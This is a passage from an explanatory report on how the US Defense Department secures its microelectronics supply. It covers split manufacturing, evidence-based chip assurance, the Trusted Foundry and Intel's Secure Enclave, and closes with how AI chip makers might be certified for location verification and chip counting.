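- have a commercial foundry make the transistors and a government factory add the wiring;
- buy advanced commercial chips off the shelf.

The institute judged them on trust, the variety of chips they could supply, long-term viability, time to production and cost. It recommended split manufacturing, as it had in 2015 after a similar comparison.

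Its main argument was that the Pentagon could use the newest commercial transistors without building a full plant and constantly updating it. The NSA had already found building and updating a plant too expensive, and buying GlobalFoundries' plants would have brought the same expenses. Off-the-shelf chips would have been cheap, but the institute considered them untrusted. Seeking new bids might have helped if anyone had wanted the contract, but IBM had been the only bidder last time.

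The institute also said that a government wiring factory could work with any commercial foundry, so the Pentagon would no longer depend on a single company. This is probably too optimistic, because each foundry has its own materials, dimensions and design rules. The government factory would have to develop a wiring process to match each foundry's transistors, and weapons programs would have to redo their layouts to switch. Having a second foundry ready would be valuable, but the preparation would have to start years before the first one left.

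The foundry would also have to agree to stop its normal process partway through and hand over unfinished wafers, which could reveal some of its manufacturing secrets. If the finished chips didn't work, the two factories might blame each other. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had little reason to accept these complications for such small orders.

The Pentagon never adopted split manufacturing on a large scale. In 2018 the institute complained that the department hadn't carried out all of the institute's 2015 recommendations and was in a more precarious position as a result. Besides the commercial obstacles, a government wiring factory would have needed money for many years, and the accreditation rule didn't clearly allow a custom chip half made by an unaccredited foundry.

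By 2020, the Pentagon's research office had chosen to rely on evidence about the chip rather than accreditation of the factory. For fiscal year 2022, the President requested $509.2 million for the department's trusted chip program, according to the DoD Inspector General. Nearly half, $243.2 million, was for secure design and the new approach. The program also paid for work on a method related to split manufacturing, in which different factories make separate small chips and a packager combines them.

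### Loading the function after manufacture

An FPGA hides its purpose more completely than a split chip does. It contains a grid of small logic blocks with wires and electronic switches between them. The customer's software turns a design into a configuration file, which sets what each block computes and which switches connect. The manufacturer sells the same blank chip for telephone networks and missiles, and never receives the military design.

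The tradeoff is that the chip is usually larger, slower and less power-efficient than an ASIC doing the same job. This matters in a small drone or missile, which has little room for a battery or cooling.

Some risk remains even though the maker doesn't know an FPGA's function, because a saboteur at the factory can attack the parts that every customer uses. For instance, all chips of a given model load their configuration file through the same circuitry, so a Trojan there could copy or corrupt the file, whatever it contained. NSA has published guidance on protecting FPGAs during manufacture, purchase, programming and first connection to other equipment.

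Anonymity protects the buyer less after the chips are made. A distributor who knows that a shipment is going to a missile company can replace the chips in it. Later, someone can tamper with the design software, a licensed block or the configuration file. By then the military's own design is exposed, so the contractor's engineers and computers need much the same protection as they would for an ASIC.

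The Air Force's GPS receiver program applied the same idea to a custom chip. The receivers use a stronger, encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake. The program argued that export restrictions shouldn't apply to the chip at the factory if its military features were loaded only after manufacture.

In August 2019, the State Department clarified that a chip was outside those restrictions as long as nobody had programmed any of its defense-specific elements. According to Coleman, the companies developing the GPS chips then obtained rulings that their designs qualified. The rulings removed a large obstacle, because the factory would otherwise have needed separate permission for each foreign engineer who saw the designs.

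Chip designers can also put a small FPGA inside an otherwise fixed custom chip. The fixed part does routine work at full speed, and the customer loads the sensitive part of the design into the FPGA after the chip is made. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page lists an evaluation of commercial products of this kind, which NSA published in December 2023.

The GPS program used other protections besides secrecy when it relied on a commercial factory. These overlapped by more than 80 percent with the department's later draft guidance for the lowest level of assurance. Coleman's panel says the experience led directly to the Pentagon's second approach.

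### Judging a chip by evidence

Quantifiable assurance means judging a chip by evidence from its design, manufacture and testing instead of by the accreditation of its maker. Much of this evidence already exists. A modern factory records which machines processed each wafer, when, and what they measured, because small deviations can ruin a batch. The Pentagon wants to use the same records to look for sabotage.

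The table gives examples from Coleman, with the question that each kind of evidence helps to answer.

| Stage | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Checks on licensed blocks, compared with the layout and the list of approved blocks | Is there a circuit that nobody ordered? |
| Design | Layout methods that prevent or reveal additions | Did anyone insert a Trojan? |
| Manufacture | Time that a batch spent between steps | Did someone have an opportunity to tamper with it? |
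| Manufacture | Machine settings and measurements | Did the factory treat this batch differently? |
| Manufacture | Records of how many wafers the factory made | Did it make extra copies? |
| Testing | Results from the wafers and from special test structures | Do the chips behave as the design predicts? |
| Testing and delivery | A permanent identity number in each chip | Did someone substitute another part? |

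Suppose a foundry starts 25 wafers for a radar program. It ships 23 and records one as scrap, so one is missing. According to the logs, the batch also waited 30 hours before a printing step, while similar batches waited about two. Neither fact proves an attack, since a machine may have broken down and someone may have forgotten to record a second damaged wafer. But an analyst now knows what to ask and which chips to send to a laboratory first.

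Accreditation relies on rules and vetted staff to keep wafers from going missing, and its custody records might also show when one does. Quantifiable assurance adds measurements that an outsider can compare with the design and with other batches, and it doesn't require every worker to have a security clearance.

Flawless factory records don't rule out a Trojan that was already in the design files. And because the factory supplies the records, a dishonest insider may be able to alter them as well as the wafers. The panel therefore wanted independent assessors to work alongside the supplier, as they do in the accredited network.

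The evidence then has to support a decision about whether to use the chip. The DoD Inspector General describes a method with three parts:

- The weapons program analyzes the possible attacks on a chip and the protections against each one.
- It writes a plan for applying the protections and justifies any risk that will remain.
- JFAC, the network of government laboratories, checks both documents for completeness and correctness.

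For the radar chip, the program might decide that a stolen design would do little harm but a hidden off switch would be disastrous. It could then spend more on checking the layout than on counting wafers. Each program has to do this work for itself, whereas an accredited supplier can use the same guards, procedures and audits for many customers.

Coleman's panel called the term "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer because nobody can measure assurance itself. The factory can measure a 30-hour delay precisely, but that doesn't give the probability that someone used the delay to sabotage the wafers. In the Pentagon's pilot project, the reviewers had no estimates of how likely or harmful each threat was and treated all threats as equal.

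The panel preferred a written "assurance case", which sets out a claim about the chip, the argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions. For example, the claim might be that nobody altered the chip's layout after approval. The case would include the file comparisons that support this claim and the assumption that the comparison software is sound. A reader who distrusts the software can then see how much of the argument depends on it.

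The panel borrowed a British safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", to decide when to stop adding protection. Under this principle, a program should keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than the reduction is worth. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody's estimate of the risk.

### Matching the protection to the harm

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance that programs can use to decide how much protection a chip needs. The level depends on what would happen if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it.

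At level 1, a system's failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability, but the military would keep its essential capabilities. At level 2, the consequences would be grave and essential capabilities might suffer, but backups would be available and the failure wouldn't spread across many other systems. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the government's existence, spread through many military systems and interrupt essential operations. The guidance doesn't apply to systems below level 1.

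The official responsible for approving the program's major milestones sets the level for the system. Engineers then ask what would happen to the system if each component failed, and read off the component's level:

| System level | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable loss | Unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

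A chip in a level 3 aircraft could therefore need only level 1 protection if its failure hardly mattered. But NSA warns against lowering the level just because a component does a simple job. A chip that manages electrical power may be simple, yet an enemy who controls it could disable everything else. A minor component with an unfiltered connection to a critical one must have at least the critical component's level. For example, a cabin-temperature controller on the same unfiltered network as the flight computer would need level 3.

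The level also determines which attacks the program has to consider. NSA compares attacks by how difficult they are for the enemy and how useful they would be. The easiest need one available point of access, public technology and few resources, while the hardest need several points of access that are difficult to reach and a national government's determination to succeed. An attack is more useful if the enemy can aim it, and if it disables or subverts a system rather than just slowing it down.

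Hiding a chip's function helps most here, because an enemy who sabotages blank FPGAs may be unable to control which systems fail, or when. NSA calls such attacks "blind" and gives them less weight at the lower levels. At level 3, it recommends a full risk analysis to find the ones that matter, because the most worrying blind attacks are often not the most expensive.

It seems reasonable not to require a minor system to withstand an attack that only a government could afford. However, rating each system separately could miss a weakness that many of them share. If 50 level 1 systems use the same FPGA, an enemy could spread the cost of one attack over all 50, and the military could lose a good deal if they all failed together.

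### A transition without a plan

In May 2020, a senior Pentagon research official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed and that the department would adopt a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that nothing it buys is safe until checked. According to the DoD Inspector General, officials cited the commercial obstacles to accrediting a leading-edge factory and said the rules did not account for custom chips whose sensitive functions could be loaded after manufacture.

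Congress had already given the Pentagon until January 1, 2021, to set security standards for the chips it bought, and purchases from January 2023 were supposed to meet them. The research office planned to use quantifiable assurance for advanced custom chips, but it didn't start the transition in earnest until July 2020. It missed the January 2021 deadline and was still revising its draft standards late that year.

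Officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of writing new procedures so quickly. Expertise was also scarce. The research office wanted NSA and the Navy's Crane laboratory to lead the work together, with NSA analyzing the threats. NSA declined in April 2021 because it couldn't expand its capacity in time, though it was still willing to help. NSA's refusal was a serious problem because a program can't choose sensible protections without knowing which attacks an enemy could carry out.

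The Inspector General's evaluation, published in May 2022, recommended updating JFAC's founding documents and either finding the resources for NSA's role or giving that role to someone else. The research office had agreed in February. On April 21, less than two weeks before publication, its deputy head wrote in a further memo that it was "not possible to create a plan" for the transition until the method had proved effective. The costs and delays for existing weapons programs were also still unknown.

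The Inspector General replied that the research office's own documents described the older approach as outdated and said the department was phasing it out. The deputy head also complained that the evaluation had misrepresented how well the trusted foundry model worked. The Inspector General hadn't tried to judge that, so the evaluation is good evidence of a missed deadline and confused planning but is little help in judging which method gives better protection.

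Some of the confusion may have come from dividing the work. After DMEA moved from the research office to the acquisition office in January 2021, the people developing the new approach and the people running the accredited network answered to different senior officials.

### Industry's objection and Congress's

*Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains*, published in October 2021 by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, examined how far "zero trust" could apply to chips. The idea comes from computer networks, where an administrator can check each request and cut off a user who behaves suspiciously. The paper argued that chip production was different because it had fewer alternatives. If a network connection looks unsafe, the system can often use another one. A weapons program that becomes suspicious of its only foundry may have to wait years for a replacement.

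The paper called zero trust for hardware "an unproven concept" with unknown costs and effectiveness. It recommended that the Pentagon test the idea before using it widely and keep accreditation in the meantime. It also criticized many existing methods for putting the burden on designers and customers instead of the manufacturers.

Two of the paper's 11 main authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had an interest in keeping the accredited network. Two others had an opposing interest because they worked for companies that sold software for designing or checking chips and could expect more business if the Pentagon demanded more evidence. The paper's caution still seems justified, because the Pentagon had announced the failure of its old model before it had tested the new one on a finished chip.

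In July 2022, a congressional committee feared that the Pentagon had created "an insurmountable hurdle" for quantifiable assurance by requiring it first to provide protection "equal to or greater than" the Trusted Foundry's. The committee noted that proving any security model is difficult. It thought the new approach would be more viable in the long run because it fitted the way commercial factories already worked.

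The committee rightly pointed out that nobody could show that a new method protects chips at least as well as the old one, because nobody had measured how well the old one works. An accredited foundry didn't have to prove that it would catch 90 percent of Trojans before the Pentagon could use it. If the department demanded that kind of proof only for the new method, it would favor the old one without evidence that it works better.

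The committee's confidence in commercial practice was less convincing. It reasoned that the methods must be affordable because companies used them to make millions of chips a day with very few defects. That may be right, but a low defect rate mainly shows that a factory can control accidental defects. Someone who knows which measurements the factory monitors can try to make a change that doesn't affect them.

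The committee wanted Coleman's review to pay particular attention to industry standards, gaps in the available data, the GPS program, and the threats both methods should face.

### The 27-expert review

Coleman's 27 experts divided into five groups covering the state of quantifiable assurance, standards, threats, the Trusted Foundry and how to implement changes. The panel met four times in person and heard briefings, some of them classified, from the Pentagon's research office, DMEA, Intel, GlobalFoundries and others. The Navy's acquisition staff declined to take part.

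The panel's conclusions are the consensus of experts who had listened to both sides, and some members worked for companies that could gain or lose from the result. The panel had evidence from the Pentagon's pilot project, which used two commercial factories to make three chip designs, but it didn't run an experiment in which people tried to sneak Trojans past each system.

In the pilot, both design teams and both factories delivered the data the government requested. They already collected all of it during normal work, except for the country of origin. Most of the extra effort went into gathering and formatting the data for the first time, so later designs should need less.

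Using the data was harder, because companies supplied so much of it, in different formats and often by hand. Reviewers usually examined one kind of data at a time, although comparing several could have been more informative. Some suppliers of design software required confidentiality agreements before anyone could look at their programs' output. The panel thought the problem of sharing proprietary data could keep the approach from growing beyond the pilot.

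The pilot uncovered inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. This is some evidence that the checks can find problems, but it doesn't show how many they missed. The pilot also covered only the lowest level of assurance and left out packaging, which the panel considered one of the riskiest stages. Reviewers were still analyzing the manufacturing data when the panel reported in August 2023.

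Even so, the panel argued against choosing between the two approaches. It summarized accreditation as trusting people and quantifiable assurance as trusting data. People with clearances can keep a secret design away from foreign engineers, which manufacturing data can't do. But the data can reveal that a batch took an unexplained detour, even when everyone who handled it had a clearance.

The best balance also depends on the factory. An old plant with little automation produces few useful records, so it has to rely mainly on its staff and procedures. At a leading-edge plant, machines do most of the work and record it in detail. The panel thought imposing the older personnel controls there would cost a lot and add little.

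It proposed letting programs add layers of protection, which it called "overlays", to ordinary commercial production. The simplest option would be a standard chip from a reputable supplier. A program could add independent data checks, and then either export controls or protection for classified information if it needed them. The Trusted Foundry would be one version of the option with protection for classified information.

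A secret custom processor could then be made in a commercial factory if people with security clearances controlled access to its design and masks and independent reviewers examined the production data. A less sensitive controller might need only the data checks. The panel believed that protecting classified information didn't require a separate production line, which would greatly affect the cost. But it had seen estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding classified protection, and considered none of them credible without more analysis.

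The plan depends on foundries agreeing to share their data, just as the old one depended on their agreeing to accreditation. The panel hoped that a common set of requirements would attract more suppliers, including some in allied countries. A standard data package should be easier to offer than a different arrangement for each weapon, but orders would still be small. The panel also wanted the government to use its subsidies for new American factories to encourage companies to take part.

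It also found that the Pentagon had few people dedicated to the work. According to the figures it received, the equivalent of about four full-time people worked on the pilot programs and fewer than two on policy, standards and guidance. Another 215 worked on chip security more broadly, but the panel couldn't tell how much of their time went to quantifiable assurance. The project also left out ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of what the military buys.

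The panel conceded that the new approach was less mature than accreditation but said that using this as "an excuse to fail to act is wrong". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands proof in advance, but it doesn't settle how much a program should rely on the new evidence before anyone has tested it against a determined attacker.

### NSA's guidance for custom chips

NSA turned the 2022 levels into practical instructions for FPGAs first. Its list of publications includes guides for all three levels and separate procedures for reviewing licensed design blocks at each level. NSA produced the current level 1 guide, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), with the Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories.

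Guidance for custom chips (ASICs) came later. On August 25, 2026, NSA released a catalog of threats to ASICs and a guide to protecting them at level 1, according to NSA's list. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reported that the catalog sorts attacks into 18 categories by their common features and the protections against them. The categories include attacks on the design requirements, computer systems, design software and licensed blocks.

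A program can now start from a published list of threats, whereas the GPS program largely had to invent its own. Reviewers should also find it easier to compare analyses from programs that use the same list.

The guidance doesn't replace the requirement to use accredited suppliers. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, welcomed it as a framework for cases that the accredited system can't cover. A program that needs one of the exceptions in Pentagon policy now has a better idea of what evidence to collect before asking to use a commercial foundry.

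For custom chips, this help is so far limited to the least critical of the three levels. In 2022, NSA listed nine guides that it had published or expected to publish, covering three levels each for FPGAs, custom chips and commercial off-the-shelf chips. Its current list has only the three for FPGAs and the first for custom chips. It has no guide at the level meant for custom chips whose failure would do the most harm, and none for commercial chips.

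The guidance is also specific to the Pentagon. In 2023, Coleman's panel found no general standard for chip assurance, though related standards existed for cars and computer security. At a workshop in January 2026, people from industry, universities and government were still asking for common terms and levels of assurance, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). They also wanted guidance for AI hardware and for products that combine several small chips in one package. Without a common standard, a foundry may have to prepare different evidence for each customer who asks whether its chips are safe.

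## How does the Pentagon now obtain leading-edge chips?

The Pentagon was already paying companies to design and make prototypes for commercial factories while officials were still working out how to judge a chip by evidence. It has since funded a secure production line at Intel, and in mid-2026 it invited bids for a contract that doesn't appear to require accreditation. Its older contract with GlobalFoundries continues, so it now has three ways to get custom chips, although the newest has no suppliers yet.

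| | Trusted Foundry contract | Secure Enclave | Rapid Assured Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | GlobalFoundries | Intel | Several foundries, still to be chosen |
| Value | Up to $3.127 billion over ten years | About $3 billion | Up to $500 million, shared |
| What the money buys | Chips, as programs order them | A secure production capability | Chips, as programs order them |
| Most advanced node | 12 nm | Intel 18A | Depends on the winners |
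| Security condition | DMEA accreditation | Extra protection within a commercial factory | A qualified factory in the continental US |

### Prototypes at Intel's expense and the Pentagon's

The Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes program, or RAMP, began in 2020. That October, the Pentagon announced $197.2 million for microelectronics work, including RAMP. According to the National Academies committee, RAMP demonstrated that the department could securely obtain state-of-the-art technology from commercial companies without relying on a closed, secure factory. A commercial factory also makes chips for other customers, so protection has to come from how the companies handle the design and check the chip.

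A follow-on program, RAMP-C (the C stands for "commercial"), started in the fall of 2021 and focused on Intel's 18A process, which was then years from production. The Pentagon's research office led the program. The Navy's Crane laboratory managed it through a flexible agreement exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules, as Intel said when the third phase began.

To design a chip for a new process, engineers need a process design kit, the files and rules that describe what the factory can make. Early versions of the kit change, so a company that starts too soon may have to redo its work. RAMP-C paid companies to take that risk. Stu Pann, an Intel executive, said in February 2024 that IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia were running test chips at the program's expense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. Through the program, Intel learned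 how prospective customers rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

The Pentagon paid for Nvidia's test chips because a leading-edge factory needs large commercial customers, and the department was trying to help Intel find some. Defense contractors also joined the program, starting with Boeing and Northrop Grumman in 2023. Two smaller firms, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in the third phase, which Intel dates to April 2024.

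Intel announced on July 28, 2026 that RAMP-C was complete. It said contractors had sent early prototypes to the factory and Intel had supported the testing. This is evidence that military designers can use 18A, but Intel named no customer that had since ordered production chips. Secrecy could explain the silence about defense products, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of named commercial customers. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, but the deal didn't commit Nvidia to having Intel make any of its chips.

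### Packaging several chips together

The State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) program pays for packaging instead of wafers. Intel won its second phase in 2020. Advanced packaging joins several small chips, often called chiplets, so closely that they can work almost like one large chip. The chiplets can come from different process nodes and even different companies.

A weapons program could save a lot of money by using 18A only for the circuits that need it. Suppose a radar needs one very fast processor along with circuits for radio signals and power control. The program could use 18A for the processor and buy the rest from older factories, including accredited ones. Gena Gleason, who runs Intel's government technologies business, recommends this approach in *Intel Secure Enclave*. Gleason has a commercial interest, but the reasoning is sound because most of the circuits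 on a military chip gain little from the newest transistors.

The drawback is that more companies contribute to each finished part, and somebody has to vouch for all of them. Packaging the chiplets in the United States makes that step easier to supervise, but securing the packaging line doesn't reveal whether a chiplet arrived with a Trojan in it.

In 2024, the National Academies committee recommended that the Pentagon continue SHIP and a successor, SHIP 2.0. The programs are for prototypes, so a contractor that wants thousands of finished parts still needs a production arrangement.

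### The Secure Enclave

On September 16, 2024, the Pentagon announced that Intel had won the first order under a $3 billion program called Secure Enclave. The Commerce Department provided the money from its chip subsidies, and the Pentagon runs the program with Commerce, according to *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024). The program is meant to adapt Intel's commercial plants to make advanced chips for the military from start to finish. *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the manufacturing process as 18A and lists intelligence agencies among the intended users.

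The award equals about 27 years of orders under the Trusted Foundry contract at the recent rate of $110 million a year. But GlobalFoundries is paid when somebody orders chips, while Intel receives Secure Enclave money for being able to make them. A program that needs an 18A chip presumably still has to pay for its design and wafers.

Gleason calls Secure Enclave "a protected overlay in Intel's commercial manufacturing environment" that covers design, wafer manufacturing and advanced packaging. Coleman's panel proposed such overlays a year before the award. Sensitive wafers go through the same machines as commercial ones, but additional controls limit who can see the designs and handle the work.

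Gleason doesn't explain what those controls are. Hawkins and King (2024), in *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military*, described the program as secretive. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with less information than they have about BAE's site in Manassas, where a certificate states the services, security category and expiry date.

Intel is probably not an accredited foundry, although it may well have the clearances it needs for classified work. Neither Gleason nor Intel's RAMP-C announcement mentions accreditation by DMEA, and the Trusted Access Program Office's list of foundries contains only GlobalFoundries. If Intel isn't accredited, a program that has it make a custom chip for a missile-defense system would need one of the exceptions in Pentagon policy. An exception shouldn't be hard to justify for 18A, because no accredited supplier offers anything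 close to it.

### The government as Intel's shareholder

In August 2025 the government took $8.9 billion of Intel's shares in exchange for money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel said $5.7 billion of the money came from its ordinary factory subsidies and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a little more than the $3 billion announced the year before. Intel promised to keep meeting its Secure Enclave obligations.

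The Commerce Department received 9.9 percent of Intel, according to GAO. That percentage has probably changed since, because Intel has sold new shares to other investors, including Nvidia.

In the same deal, Commerce removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six subsidized factory projects. It had been paying Intel as the company built plants, installed machines and reached agreed levels of production. Under the new terms, a project counted as complete once Intel had spent enough on it, and Commerce decided that Intel had already done so. Intel has received the full $7.865 billion and no longer has to report progress against the old milestones.

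The exchange for shares didn't cancel Intel's duties to the Pentagon under Secure Enclave, which is a separate award. But the enclave is an addition to Intel's commercial factories and depends on them. The government could once withhold payment if Intel fell behind on those factories, and it gave up that power for shares. Shares are a poor substitute for payment milestones for making sure a particular plant opens, because an owner of 9.9 percent can be outvoted, though they might turn out to be a good investment.

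Intel's technology is doing better than this might suggest. In January 2026 the company launched its Core Ultra Series 3 processors for personal computers, the first products built on 18A. It told stockholders that it expected to use 18A and its variants for several generations of its own processors. The military would therefore share a process that Intel needs for its own products.

Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, is much weaker. It had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the whole Secure Enclave award would cover its losses for a little over four months. Only $293 million of the revenue, or 5 percent, came from outside customers, and nearly all the rest came from work for Intel itself. The first outside customer Intel has named under its current chief executive,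 the security company Fortinet, chose the older Intel 4 process.

### Rapid Assured Access

DMEA's newest contract would bring in other manufacturers. In March 2026 the agency asked companies what they could offer under a program called Rapid Assured Access, and in late June it invited bids.

Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026) sets out a plan for TAPO to negotiate terms once with each foundry, so that weapons programs and their contractors could place orders on those terms. TAPO would administer the contracts but wouldn't be the main customer. Prices could be revised every year or two, and TAPO could add suppliers later to fill gaps in technology. The contracts would cover prototypes, production, masks, packaging and testing.

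Rapid Assured Access also covers older processes. The March notice gives examples ranging from 7 nanometers to 1 micron (1,000 nanometers), a process that dates from the 1980s. Whether Rapid Assured Access yields any leading-edge chips depends on who bids.

In the notice, DMEA asks whether a company can provide a trusted flow for work classified up to Secret in an accredited facility, and whether it can comply with military export controls. It introduces both questions with the words "While not required". *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes the later invitation to bid, which requires suppliers to run "production-qualified" foundries in the continental United States, cover several process nodes, and offer design kits and supporting services. Jamison doesn't list accreditation among the conditions.

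A foundry apparently needs only a qualified factory in the United States to join. This is a real change for TAPO, which the Defense Microelectronics Activity (2023) described three years earlier as chartered to find and accredit trusted suppliers. Production qualification shows that a process reliably makes working chips, but it isn't meant to show that nobody has tampered with them.

This changes the contract but not the rule about which chips need an accredited supplier. Under Instruction 5200.44, a program with a custom chip for one of the most important systems would still have to choose an accredited foundry from the list, if there is one, or get an exception. DMEA says the contracts are for projects of any classification, so some orders will surely require the trusted flow that the contract leaves optional. For less sensitive chips, programs would get an easy way to use factories that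 DMEA has never audited.

Bids were originally due on July 27. The Defense Microelectronics Activity amended its invitation five times in July, twice revising the criteria for choosing winners, and extended the deadline to August 6. No award appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

The $500 million is a shared limit on orders, and the Pentagon has not promised to spend it all. Companies are unlikely to build a factory to win part of it, but those that already have one may be interested because they would only have to negotiate with the Pentagon once.

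### TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas

Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are also building advanced factories in the United States with American subsidies. By July 2025, according to GAO, the Commerce Department had promised TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three projects, and Samsung $4.7 billion for four. Together the two companies had about 45 percent of the money Commerce had awarded under its main subsidy program, twice Intel's share. These figures exclude Secure Enclave.

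Neither TSMC nor Samsung has a publicly known arrangement with the Pentagon comparable to Intel's. But the National Academies committee thought the department would need to work with foreign manufacturers for as long as they led the industry. Jamison describes Rapid Assured Access as open to any company with a suitable factory in the continental United States, and doesn't list American ownership as a condition. Either company could therefore be eligible if its American plants offer enough different processes.

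Unclassified work would be the natural place to start, because classified chips would require a security agreement that could separate the American plant from its parent company. Some unclassified designs would still fall under military export controls.

The military may benefit from these plants without sending them a design. Accreditation doesn't apply to standard chips, and an American company that sells processors or FPGAs can have them made in Arizona or Texas instead of Taiwan. That would protect the supply from a blockade of Taiwan. It would do little about tampering, although American investigators could visit the factory more easily. GAO found that some of the subsidy agreements encourage companies to build relationships with the FBI and share intelligence about threats, which is a much weaker safeguard than an audit.

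### Is the bargain a good one?

The best argument for using commercial factories is that their chips are much better. Gleason says that 18A can deliver five times the power efficiency of the company's 16-nanometer-class process, or twice the performance, in as little as a tenth of the area. These are a manufacturer's best-case figures, and she doesn't compare 18A with GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process. But even half that improvement would matter in a satellite, which has little power to spare and can't easily get rid of heat.

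The National Academies committee accepted that getting these chips would mean weaker control, and said the Trusted Foundry Program had limited the department's choice of partners.

One argument for accreditation is that a faster chip is no use if an enemy has seen the design or can switch it off. That argument is strong for a nuclear command system, which may work well with older chips. It is weaker for a small drone that needs a modern processor, especially if the alternative is a standard chip from a factory in Taiwan. Secure Enclave may be a reasonable compromise, but its controls are hard to judge because nobody outside the program can examine them.

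Dependence on subsidies is a more awkward problem. The committee noted that Congress had funded the chip subsidies for only five years, but it expected American factories to need help for longer, so it suggested extending tax credits and loan guarantees. Congress provided no new money even for Secure Enclave. It required the existing chip subsidies to pay for the program, which is why Intel's ordinary grant fell from the $8.5 billion first proposed. If a later Congress stops funding the subsidies, the Pentagon's own orders won't keep a leading-edge plant open. Those orders were never enough to do so, even when IBM held the contract, and subsidies at least make the cost public.

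The committee also warned against relying on a single "national champion", and called the record of such companies in high technology "highly problematic". It wanted several foundries in the United States or allied countries to compete for the Pentagon's business. So far the department has one supplier with a secure line at the leading edge, and that supplier's foundry business is losing money, as IBM's was in 2014.

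Intel has stronger reasons to stay than IBM did. Its foundry business takes in about as much in one quarter as IBM's chip business did in four years, and Intel plans to make its own main products on 18A. But IBM also needed chips for its own computers, and it still gave up its factories.

Rapid Assured Access could reduce the dependence on Intel if another leading-edge manufacturer joins. With three foundries under contract, the Pentagon could start a project at any of them, but most chips would still have only one source because each design is tied to one factory's process.

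DMEA has at least tried to learn from IBM's departure. In its March notice, it calls ordinary commercial warnings about discontinued processes inadequate and asks whether foundries can give 12 months' notice. That would be an improvement, but a program could still run out of time to buy its chips. The Pentagon's plan for lifetime purchases of IBM's chips relied on a budget that was almost two years away.

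## Could AI chip manufacturers be certified in the same way?

The Pentagon accredits chipmakers because it will use their chips. A government that wanted to limit who can train powerful AI systems would instead want to know where other people's chips are, and perhaps what they are computing. It could require manufacturers to build in a feature that helps it find out, but it would then need some assurance that they had done so properly.

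A certificate for an AI chip factory would have to support three claims:

- Every chip contains the required feature, and nobody has altered it.
- The factory's records include every working chip it made.
- Nobody has leaked the design, or the secret keys that the feature depends on.

Location verification, the feature that Congress has discussed most, depends on all of these. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate less precise, but using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

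If someone at the factory copied the key, a small computer in Singapore could answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If someone altered the circuit so that it leaked its key, a smuggler could do the same later. And if the factory made an extra batch off the records, no server would ever query those chips.

Counting AI chips is hard because some of the chips on every wafer don't work, and outsiders don't know how many. A wafer has room for roughly 60 of the largest AI processors, so 1,000 wafers could hold about 60,000. If 75 percent of them worked and the factory reported 70 percent, it could hide about 3,000 working processors. A certifier would need to check the test results and the scrapped chips as well as the shipping records.

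### From design to server

Nvidia's Blackwell is an accelerator, a chip specialized for AI calculations. A typical version combines two large processor chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processors very quickly. The table lists the best-known companies at each step, though other companies also do some of the work.

| Step | Main companies and places | What a certifier would need to establish |
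|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | The approved design contains the feature, and Nvidia's own keys are safe |
| Masks and wafers | TSMC, Taiwan and Arizona | The masks match the approved design, and the wafer count is complete |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, an American company with plants in Taiwan and Japan | How many stacks went to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Every processor that arrived left in a recorded package or went to scrap |
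| Final testing | King Yuan Electronics, Taiwan | Each chip has one identity and one key, and rejected chips are destroyed |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries | Which chip went into which server |

Much of DMEA's accreditation scheme would carry over to AI chips, because it already covers design, masks, wafers, packaging and testing. The scheme has no category for loading keys or assembling servers. High-bandwidth memory would also be an awkward fit, because DMEA's rule is about custom chips and this memory is closer to a standard product.

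Memory makers would be useful mainly for checking everyone else's count. The 3,000 hidden processors in the example would make 1,500 accelerators, which would need 12,000 stacks of memory. If the memory makers had delivered 12,000 more stacks than the counted accelerators needed, the certifier would know that something was wrong. The check would fail if the memory for the hidden processors came from a company outside the scheme.

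Testing needs particular care because manufacturers often give chips their identities at this stage. If the tester's computer creates each chip's secret key and writes it into the chip, a dishonest employee can keep a copy. It is safer to have the chip create its own secret key and give out only a matching public key. A server can use the public key to check the chip's answers but not to forge them. The certifier then doesn't have to trust the tester to keep the keys secret, although a tester could still register a fake chip.

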